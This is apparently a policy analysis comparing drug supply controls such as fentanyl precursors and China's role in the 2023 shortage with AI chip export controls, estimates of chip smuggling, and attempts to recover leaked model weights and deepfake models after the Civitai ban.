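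The reasoning is sound, but it does not show how much of fentanyl's rise prohibition caused. Heroin had been illegal for generations before fentanyl displaced it, so prohibition alone cannot explain the timing. Fentanyl is also cheap to produce because it requires no poppy fields or harvest, and that low cost would have attracted sellers even if the border had been lightly guarded.

Enforcement can also weaken the drugs that users buy. Methamphetamine purity fell by more than three quarters in California in 1995, and Australian heroin became about half as pure in 2001. In both cases sellers stretched a scarce drug by diluting it. So smugglers may prefer to transport a potent drug, while street dealers sell it in a weaker form.

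Methamphetamine sometimes became purer after precursor controls. When Canada regulated precursors in 2003, purity in the United States rose by about 16 percentage points after the first phase of regulation and 14 after the second. Giommoni and colleagues attribute the increase to Mexican producers filling the gap. Controls that mainly hurt small, unskilled producers can shift their customers to larger organisations that make a better product.

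Nitazenes, another group of potent synthetic opioids, may be the next test of the potency argument. They appear increasingly often in toxicology reports, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and producers make them from different chemicals than fentanyl. If controls on fentanyl precursors push traffickers towards nitazenes, that will support the argument more directly than the switch from heroin to fentanyl did.

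### China's ban on fentanyl-type drugs

Chinese companies were at first an important source of finished fentanyl. In 2019 China banned fentanyl-type drugs as a class. The ban covers new variants in advance, so a chemist can't slightly alter a banned molecule and legally sell the result until the government bans that too.

The ban worked against the finished drugs, but suppliers turned to unregulated precursors. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* describes how production moved to Mexico and British Columbia. The Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels already had laboratories and smuggling routes for other drugs, much as Colombian traffickers had the means to replace Peruvian coca in the 1990s. Once international rules covered the two main fentanyl precursors, suppliers began shipping alternatives.

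However, only part of the supply chain had moved. Producers in Mexico and Canada still bought their chemicals from China, so the Chinese government could still disrupt the supply of fentanyl to the United States and Canada.

### The fentanyl shortage of 2023

Deaths from synthetic opioids in the United States peaked at 76,000 in 2023. They began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, Science, January 2026) argues that fentanyl had become scarce.

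Purity is the main evidence. Petrova (2026) reports in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* that the average purity of seized fentanyl powder rose through 2022, peaked at about 25 percent in early 2023 and fell to about 11 percent by the end of 2024. The amount of fentanyl in counterfeit pills also fell. The number of seizures dropped by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, although fentanyl remained a political priority.

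Vangelov and colleagues also searched the online forum Reddit for "drought" and related words, and read the posts to check that users were complaining about a lack of fentanyl. Complaints jumped in July 2023, just as deaths began to fall. They became so common that moderators temporarily banned them, and they surged again after the ban ended in mid-2024.

The team looked at Canada to find where the shortage began. American dealers mostly sell fentanyl made by Mexican cartels, whereas criminal groups in Canada make their own, so tighter control of the Mexican border or fighting between cartels should have had little effect on Canadians. But opioid deaths in Canada began falling in the third quarter of 2023, and ambulance calls and hospital admissions fell too. Canadian laboratories also found more of fentanyl's chemical relatives in street drugs, which suggests that dealers were replacing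 a scarce ingredient.

The two countries had very different policies towards drug users, but producers in both relied on Chinese precursors. Vangelov and colleagues therefore suggest that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

Three of the study's six authors had earlier doubted that such effects last. Reuter and Caulkins had asked in 2003 whether the benefits of precursor controls were worth the costs. Harold Pollack, in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, had called the gains from the 1995 methamphetamine shortage "rather fleeting". They were therefore unlikely to be looking for a success to credit to drug enforcement. They could still have misread the data, however, and critics have raised several objections.

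### Was there really a shortage?

The street price of fentanyl did not rise. A fall in supply should normally push the price up, so some researchers think demand fell as well. Inter-American Dialogue notes that fentanyl had killed many of its users, and that people in their twenties seem less inclined to take it up than older Americans were. But Reuter says in a news report carried by ArcaMax that there is little evidence that demand fell, because prices did not go down.

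The street price of a drug can stay flat during a severe shortage because dealers often prefer diluting the drug to openly raising the price. If a gram of street powder cost the same while its purity fell from 25 to 11 percent, the price of a pure gram rose by about 127 percent. Demand may have fallen too, but prices alone cannot show by how much.

Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* argues that lower purity does not prove lower supply, because dealers may have sold as many bags and pills as before with less fentanyl in each. In that case users would still have received less fentanyl, and the amount of fentanyl matters most for overdoses. Filter's stronger point, which Vangelov and colleagues acknowledge, is that people who post on Reddit do not represent fentanyl users in general.

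The seizure figures also have weaknesses. Some samples come from wholesale shipments, which are purer than street drugs, so a change in the mix of samples could move the average purity. A senior American drug enforcement official told Inter-American Dialogue that seizures fell because the Trump administration had moved agents to immigration work. That may explain figures from 2025 onwards, but not the 37 percent fall, which came before Trump returned to office.

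### Other explanations for the fall in deaths

Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, became much easier to get during these years. The federal government also abolished the special licence doctors had needed to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. Midgette and Reuter (2026) found in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* that neither change was large enough to explain a fall of about 50 percent in fentanyl deaths between June 2023 and August 2025. Reuter also co-wrote the Science study, so this is not an independent check. The Canadian comparison also limits how much of the fall American policy can explain.

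The comparison between the two countries is weaker evidence against an explanation based on the COVID-19 pandemic, which affected both. In a commentary described by the Cato Institute, Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal say they think the pandemic pushed overdose deaths above their long-term trend by disrupting treatment, work and social life. Deaths would then have fallen as those disruptions ended. The pandemic may also have hastened the deaths of the most vulnerable users, leaving fewer people at high risk.

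Burke and Jalal do not rule out a shortage, and their explanation fits the overall size of the fall better than its suddenness. The pandemic's effects faded gradually and at different times in different places, so their fading would not obviously cause purity to drop or users to start complaining of a drought in July 2023. But the deaths of so many users could have made the fall larger than the shortage alone would have.

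Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, argues that users changed their behaviour. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026), he says fewer people are starting to use fentanyl, many users are cutting back, and many no longer use it alone. He adds that deaths fell in some parts of the country before others, which the Science study does not explain. A shortage could spread unevenly if some dealers had larger stocks, but nobody has shown this happened.

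Dealers have also mixed fentanyl with other substances, including xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that puts people to sleep, so they inject less often. This could have reduced deaths even without a fentanyl shortage, or a shortage may have led dealers to add more xylazine.

### China's role

The evidence that fentanyl became scarce is stronger than the evidence that China caused the shortage. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping announced their agreement on precursors in November 2023, months after deaths began to fall. Chinese authorities then arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict roughly 55 more substances. The Chinese embassy says the government closed 286 companies and removed about 160,000 advertisements, but its count starts in October 2023, after the shortage began.

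Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the study, suggests that China may have started its crackdown before the announcement. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts this. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that relations between the two governments were poor in mid-2023, and that China would have wanted to publicise any help it was giving.

People in the Chinese chemical trade describe a partial crackdown. An employee of a manufacturer in Hubei province said that some companies had left the business after 2023 and that officials watched advertising and regulated substances more closely. But the employee also said that sales of controlled chemicals to customers abroad continued and were "not much trouble". The US Drug Enforcement Administration reported that some suppliers had become wary of foreign buyers.

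A problem somewhere in the Chinese chemical trade is the most likely cause of the shortage, because no other explanation fits the Canadian case as well. Civil war within the Sinaloa cartel may have reduced American supplies, but it started more than a year after deaths began to fall and cannot directly explain a shortage among Canadian producers. The problem in China might have involved fewer willing suppliers or local enforcement as well as orders from Beijing. Giommoni and colleagues found no study of fentanyl precursors that met their evidence standards, and China's secrecy about enforcement makes such a study difficult.

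### Deaths and supply since 2024

About 82,000 Americans died of drug overdoses of all kinds in 2024. Singer's *Why Overdose Deaths Are Falling* cites figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showing 69,973 deaths in the year to December 2025. That is slightly below the 70,630 deaths in 2019, before the pandemic, when the number was already very high.

By August 2025, fentanyl deaths had been falling for more than two years, longer than the 18 months California's methamphetamine market took to recover. Caulkins told Inter-American Dialogue that traffickers' failure to find another source of precursors was "a puzzle", since the trade normally adapts quickly. He thinks recent enforcement in Mexico, Canada and the United States may have helped prolong the shortage, though it came too late to have started it.

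The Cato Institute expects other suppliers to take over, because precursors also come from India, Myanmar and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. So far the trade has recovered more slowly than that prediction implied. Switching suppliers may be harder than it looks if traffickers need large, regular deliveries from people they trust, as Australian heroin importers did.

Vangelov and colleagues warn that the incentive to restore supply will last as long as demand does, and urge governments to expand treatment in the meantime. Supply may recover through nitazenes rather than fentanyl. Traffickers who switched would no longer need fentanyl's precursors, so deaths could rise again even if China kept those chemicals scarce.

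## Export controls on AI chips and chip smuggling

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Like controls on methamphetamine ingredients, this policy targets an input that very few factories make. But the buyers include some of the world's richest technology companies. Selling export-controlled chips is also legal inside China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development. A chip reseller in Shenzhen therefore needs much less extra profit to make up for the risk than a cocaine dealer in Chicago does. Most of the legal risk falls on the people outside China who divert the chips.

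### A narrow point of supply

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI models, and a few others, such as AMD and Google, design most of the rest. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of their most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines.

No drug has a supply chain as narrow as that of AI chips. A new coca farmer needs land and seedlings, whereas a new chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, even for a company that can buy the chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies restrict sales of these machines as well as the chips. The machine controls make it harder for China to produce its own chips, which are the most obvious substitute.

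Once the chips leave the factory, the number of companies handling them grows again. Server builders, resellers and data centres in many countries lawfully buy them in large numbers, and any of these buyers can pass them on. Customs officers must then pick out a few illegal shipments from a large legal trade.

### Four years of changing rules

The rules have changed direction several times. Epoch AI and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, describe the main changes.

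| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits, and a month later it covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restrictions, after which China restricts H20 imports itself |
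| January 2026 | It starts considering sales of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | It restricts the renting of advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies |

The 2025 restriction on the H20 is the closest thing to an experiment on how legal supply affects smuggling. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s since 2024. After the legal supply stopped, smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when Washington lifted the restriction, so some customers may prefer a weaker legal chip to a better smuggled one. But the H20 restriction cannot explain all of the smuggling, because the most popular smuggled chip that summer was the B200, which American companies could never legally sell to China.

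The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) created a legal way to export the H200 to China. An exporter must show that American customers will not face delays, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the company sells for use in the United States. Chatham House notes that the Trump administration also put a 25 percent tariff on these chips.

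Few chips took this route. In September, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) described Nvidia's first small shipments after months of almost none. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H100- and H200-generation chips to China in its latest quarter, then stopped shipping them despite having American approval.

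Meanwhile, the government was closing indirect routes. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence wherever it is. The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), goes much further by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already supply such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts software that recommends products or posts on shopping sites and social media.

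The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, although most American companies operating there are exempt. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also formally repealed the January 2025 rule on chips and closed weights, which the government had never enforced.

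### What restricted servers cost in China

The controls had little visible effect on prices in their first years. The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Epoch AI thinks smuggled hardware sold in 2024 and 2025 could have resold for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One broker arranged an order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. Other cases in Epoch's list imply that the manufacturer's price was about half that, roughly $25,000 per H100. In mid-2025 a Chinese distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said "There's no shortage", according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times investigation.

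Prices rose steeply in 2026. The table shows prices for the B300, a server that contains eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips and costs about $550,000 in the United States. The figures up to October come from *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The November figure comes from Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). The December figure comes from 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports.

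| Date in 2026 | Asking price in China | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|
| April | $0.8 to $1.0 million | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| September | over $2.2 million | over 4 |
| 10 October | over $2.5 million | over 4.6 |
| Late November | up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 |
| Early December | $3.0 million | about 5.5 |

Older chips became more expensive too. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that servers with the five-year-old A100 chip had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Some buyers were adapting chips made for video games instead.

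By the drug economists' test, this looks like a supply shock, similar in size to the tripling of Australian heroin prices in 2001. But the data are much worse than the drug data. The American government's cocaine prices come from thousands of purchases by undercover agents, while the server prices are asking prices, and nobody knows how many servers sell at those prices.

Caijing gives good reasons for doubt. It followed a speculator who spent two months hunting for B300 servers without completing a deal. He once joined 40 or 50 people outside a Shenzhen hotel where an owner of servers was supposedly staying, and found that they were all middlemen like himself. Another seller would sell him one server only if he also ordered eight for later delivery. Would-be buyers sent him forged bank records. Many people may therefore be quoting a price for the same server, or for one that does not exist.

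Reports also conflict on whether the servers are available. According to 方, resellers in Shenzhen told reporters that the B300 was out of stock, but a week earlier Ferreira had described it as openly for sale. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that sellers had put thousands of B300s on the market after the November rule.

Rents are a useful check because they cover chips already running. Rents for B300s in China rose by nearly 10 percent in the weeks after mid-November, while in the United States they fell about 7 percent between October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. A worldwide surge in demand would have raised rents in both countries, so something specific to China probably caused the difference, and the new rule is the obvious candidate. But a few weeks of data are not enough to tell whether the gap will last.

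The rents also make the highest server prices look doubtful. If the American rent is for a single chip, a server with eight chips earns about $500,000 in a year of constant use. At that rate, a $550,000 server would earn back its price in 13 months, but a $3 million server would take six years, and its chips would be badly out of date by then. Either rents in China are far above American rents, or only a few desperate buyers pay the prices that sellers quote.

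### How many chips get through

Estimates of smuggling have grown rapidly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed in 2023 that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand (CNAS 2023). *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS 2025) put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000.

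CNAS modelled two ways of diverting chips. Shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in other countries, while front companies posing as cloud providers buy large quantities directly. CNAS set a range for each uncertain number, such as how many front companies exist and how much each one orders, and ran the calculation many times with random values from those ranges. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though they may exaggerate and several may list the same chips.

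Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It converts each chip into the number of H100s with the same processing speed, because one B200 does the work of several older chips. The median estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3 percent of the world's.

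One half of Epoch's method starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing, about 280,000 H100-equivalents in all. In simplified form:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Assuming that half of the alleged chips reached China, the total number smuggled is 175,000 if investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, 560,000 if they detect a quarter, and 1.4 million if they detect a tenth. Epoch considers all three rates plausible. Nobody has measured detection for chips, so Epoch based its central figure, a quarter, partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

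The other half multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles. The two halves gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is encouraging, but the second half takes much of its method and several numbers from CNAS. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figures and estimated 452,000. The three estimates therefore support one another less than they seem to.

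Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the allegedly smuggled chips. One is a criminal case involving the server maker Super Micro, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's data centres. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China.

Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap of about $3 billion, since a smuggler has to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but not from Chinese customs. But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so smuggling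 may not account for all of the gap.

### Prosecutions

Criminal cases have grown along with the estimates. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over $390 million worth of servers, which news reports linked to Nvidia chips. American cases from that year involved fewer chips. The company Hao Global diverted 1,776 H100-generation chips, and a case involving another company, ALX Solutions, covered about 1,600.

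In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, but Epoch AI reads it as suggesting that at least half of the chips got there.

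In October, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in California. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in November the US treasury secretary asked who at Nvidia had overseen compliance with the export rules, and that the company's board took direct charge of the matter.

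The Australian heroin shortage suggests that breaking up a large smuggling organisation achieves more than seizing its shipments. The timing of the rise in B300 asking prices is consistent with this. Prices were still within their old range in April, soon after the Super Micro charges, and had more than doubled by September. But the May guidance came out during the same period and demand for AI computing was growing, so nobody can say how much the prosecutions contributed to the rise.

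Before 2026, smugglers faced little risk. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice what BIS spent in a year on enforcing all its export controls. At late-2026 prices, the profits would be far larger, which should attract new smugglers.

### From the price of chips to the cost of a model

A higher chip price matters only as far as it makes AI more expensive to develop. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the breakdown of development costs for several leading models, including GPT-4. AI chips accounted for 23 to 32 percent of the total, other server parts and networking equipment for 24 to 35 percent, staff for 29 to 49 percent, and energy for 2 to 6 percent.

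If developers pay each extra dollar themselves and change nothing else, the calculation is simple:

rise in total cost = share of chips in the cost × rise in the price of chips

A 50 percent premium on the chips alone therefore adds 12 to 16 percent to the total cost. But smugglers mostly sell complete servers. If the premium applies to all the hardware, which makes up 47 to 67 percent of the cost, the total rises by 24 to 34 percent. By comparison, doubling the cost of importing cocaine would add about 12 percent to its retail price if the increase were likewise passed on dollar for dollar.

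A developer that paid five times the American price for all its hardware would spend roughly three to four times as much to develop a model. Few developers are likely to pay that much for all of it, since they also own older chips, rent some and buy others in China. If smuggled hardware supplied a third of a developer's computing at a 50 percent premium, its total costs would rise by only 8 to 11 percent. If that third cost five times the American price, they would rise by about 60 to 90 percent.

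These shares come from American companies that paid ordinary prices. Staff in China may cost less, which would make hardware a larger part of the budget there, so a premium would raise total costs more.

The largest companies may be limited more by the supply of chips than by money. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A developer that needs 50,000 chips in one place cannot easily assemble them from sellers who offer a few servers each, even if it is willing to pay their price. The premium may therefore understate the effect of the controls on the biggest training projects.

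### What replaces the missing chips

Supporters and critics of the controls disagree mainly about whether Chinese companies can make up for the chips they cannot buy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that limiting China's supply of chips is the best way to stop its developers from matching American ones. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, opposes relaxing the controls because he thinks the Chinese company Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. Chatham House considers this thinking outdated. It accepts that the controls leave Chinese companies with less computing power but argues that those companies are adapting to the shortage instead of falling behind.

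Both sides cite the same substitutes, so it matters which ones the controls created. A substitute that would have appeared anyway limits what the controls can achieve, but it is not a harm they caused.

#### Renting computing abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can use one in another country over the internet. This was generally legal until November 2026. Chinese companies with foreign customers would have rented some computing abroad even without the controls, but the controls gave other Chinese companies a strong reason to do so, because renting was a lawful way to use chips they could not buy.

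Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent worldwide. Chinese companies could rent at most that many, and probably rent far fewer. But if they rented only a tenth of those 9 million, they would get more computing power than from all the chips smuggled, by Epoch's central estimate. Work that focuses only on smuggling may therefore have missed the larger gap in the controls.

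ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot close such gaps without requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. The November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to check who owns and controls the companies they serve. Customers then turned to renting inside China, which raised rents there, so replacing the lost supply abroad has so far come at a cost. A large data centre is also harder to hide than a shipment of servers, but a Chinese customer might still rent through a company that conceals its ownership.

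#### Chinese-made chips

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, and Huawei released an AI chip in 2019. China would probably have kept trying without the controls, since no large country likes to depend on a rival for such an important product. Beijing's decision to restrict H20 imports just after Washington had allowed them again also suggests this, because a government that only wanted as many chips as possible would have let them in.

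The controls changed the customers' behaviour more clearly than the government's. Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia after the controls began. Of the notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025, CNAS knew the hardware used for 22, and only two of those were built with Chinese chips. By late 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. Chinese experts told Global Times that American pressure could speed up this change. These experts have an interest in presenting the controls as futile, but the timing makes their claim plausible.

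Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two obstacles for Chinese chipmakers. American controls on manufacturing equipment make it expensive for them to produce chips in large numbers, and the software for their chips is unreliable and poorly documented. A shortage of Nvidia chips could help with the software, which should improve as more engineers use Chinese chips and fix the faults, but higher demand alone will not bring down the cost of production.

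American authorities never had a similar advantage over methamphetamine producers, who switched to other easily obtained chemicals. A government that restricts both a product and the machines for making its substitute is more likely to keep supply low. The strategy depends on continued cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, which make many of the chipmaking machines. Chatham House warns that Washington's frequent policy changes make it harder for allies to plan.

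#### Doing more with each chip

Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek, which released highly competitive models at a much lower cost than American developers. Chatham House attributes this to better use of memory and training on artificially generated data. Some Chinese developers may also save computing through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

A shortage plausibly made DeepSeek's engineers work harder on efficiency, and some of their methods suited the weaker chips they were allowed to buy. But efficiency was already improving quickly before the controls, as the estimate Kembery cites shows. American developers with far more chips have also kept finding ways to use less computing, since any saving lets them train a better model on the same hardware. Amodei made this argument about DeepSeek, saying its costs were roughly what the existing trend would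 predict. He runs a competing company, so he is not a neutral judge, but the pre-2022 trend supports him.

Efficient methods also spread, especially when developers publish them. If two rival companies adopt a method that halves the computing needed for a given result, the one with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much useful computing. Controls can therefore help keep Chinese developers behind American ones even as DeepSeek and others improve. They are much less suited to keeping a particular dangerous capability out of reach, because each year a smuggler has to deliver fewer chips to make that capability possible.

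## Attempts to take back leaked or published weights

Chip controls act before a model exists. Once outsiders have a model's weights, anyone who wants to stop its use has to find and remove the copies. Companies have tried this several times since 2023, and they usually made the copies harder to find but could not get rid of them.

### Two leaked language models

In February 2023 Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to researchers only. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how people at research institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. Meta decided on each application separately. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

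Copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop, and one person asked Meta to post the link on its own code page. Users also uploaded the weights to GitHub and Hugging Face, two large websites for sharing code and AI models. Meta sent takedown requests, and GitHub disabled a popular download tool. But such requests only work against a company that hosts the files, and BitTorrent has no central operator to receive them.

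In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so it had little reason after that to chase copies of an older and weaker model. The leak shows that case-by-case approval kept the weights private for only a week, but it is a poor test of how much a determined owner could recover.

Mistral made little effort to take back a leaked model. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's unpublished models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. Mistral had put a hidden mark in the copy, which can help identify a leaker but cannot recover the file. Mensch did not demand the file's removal and suggested that the user credit Mistral.

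The Mistral leak came from someone the company had trusted with a copy, and the LLaMA leak probably did too. In October 2022, by contrast, intruders stole the image model of NovelAI, a subscription service, and hobbyists soon merged it into free models.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, a website for sharing image-generating models, provides a better test because it deleted a large class of models at once and researchers had already listed them. Most were adapters, small files that adjust a larger model so that it draws a particular person, object or style. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 221,304 adapters on the site in January 2025, of which 33,804 (15 percent) were labeled as imitating a real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found a similar number across Civitai and Hugging Face, with the overwhelming majority on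 Civitai. People used many of them to make sexual images of women without their consent.

Payment companies applied most of the pressure to act. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes the first round of rules, in April 2025, which banned some sexual content and stopped users earning money from images of real people. In May the site banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new American and European laws, and predicted that the ban would at least temporarily hamper people making such images.

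Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their models, and users used it to make copies. They organised on Discord, a chat service, and shared a program that uploaded models to Hugging Face in batches. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had found more than 5,000 of them there, while Civitai had deleted at least 50,000. The 50,000 figure is higher than Wagner and Cetinic's January count, perhaps because users had added more models or because versions of the same model were counted differently.

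About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared publicly within two months. The true share was probably higher, because nobody can count private copies. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, the restored models may also have accounted for much more than a tenth of the use.

The copies had names such as "Test model", so someone who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity found nothing. To find a copy, a user had to enter the model's old name or address on a separate website that the archivists had built. A newcomer might never learn that this website existed, but a regular user who followed the discussion on Discord would have lost almost no access.

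### What Hugging Face did

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its rules prohibited nonconsensual sexual content but did not explicitly mention models of real people. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the models were still available more than a week after 404 Media's report. Transformer then sent the company a list of the models' addresses. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of those models but not others, and had not banned the main uploaders.

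Later searches found plenty of related material. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for terms such as "realistic", "girl" and "undress", though such common words also match models unrelated to abuse. For *Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026), AI Forensics monitored requests to widely used tools on Hugging Face. It found that 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person.

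In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) give the most detailed account of where deleted models went. They searched eight model-sharing sites for image models whose descriptions advertised something that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947, mostly for sexual content or for copying protected characters. Only 935 were advertised for imitating real people, whereas Wagner and Cetinic had counted 33,804 such models on Civitai alone.

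The two studies counted differently, so the apparent fall of 97 percent cannot show how many of these models still exist. Wagner and Cetinic used Civitai's own labels, while Wang and colleagues relied on ten search terms for this category and would have missed a copy called "Test model". The comparison does suggest that such models became much harder to find by an ordinary search, which is what a casual user would try.

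One of the eight sites, CivArchive, indexes models stored elsewhere and publishes no content rules. It listed 8,318 of the harmful models, including 997 (12 percent) that were still available through it after disappearing from Civitai. Wang and colleagues also found that a large batch of models from Civitai appeared there on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first round of new rules. They suggest that creators may have been moving to a laxer site. It seems more likely that archivists were making backups, because everything on CivArchive comes from other sites and the number of new harmful models on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

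The archive's entries pointed to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could have closed those accounts, much as Australian police could concentrate on a few large heroin importers. But the accounts would have been easier to replace than the importers. Two of the collections also held the same 9,982 files, so deleting one would have left every file available in the other.

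Even the creators of these models struggle to control copies. Four of them added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases to their models' descriptions, partly so that sites with strict censorship would delete unauthorised copies.

Wang and colleagues want model-sharing sites to exchange hashes, short codes computed from a file that identify exact copies of it. A site could then block a model that another site had banned, even if it had been renamed. Changing the file even slightly produces a different hash, so this would mainly stop people who re-upload models without altering them. But the archivists were re-uploading unaltered copies, and no group of sites had worked together to stop them. The Civitai case therefore measures displacement to a site that made little effort to prevent it.

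### Closures of dark-web drug markets

Police have more experience with online drug markets. These operate on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach through software that hides their location. Sellers mail drugs to customers, who pay in cryptocurrency and rate what they receive.

In November 2014, American and European police closed Silk Road 2.0 and several other markets in Operation Onymous. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni, 2017) compared dealers' activity and prices before and after the raids. Many dealers retired, but the effect on the markets was limited and soon faded. Prices did not rise, contrary to the risks and prices theory. Two of the largest markets, Agora and Evolution, had escaped the raids and could take the displaced customers.

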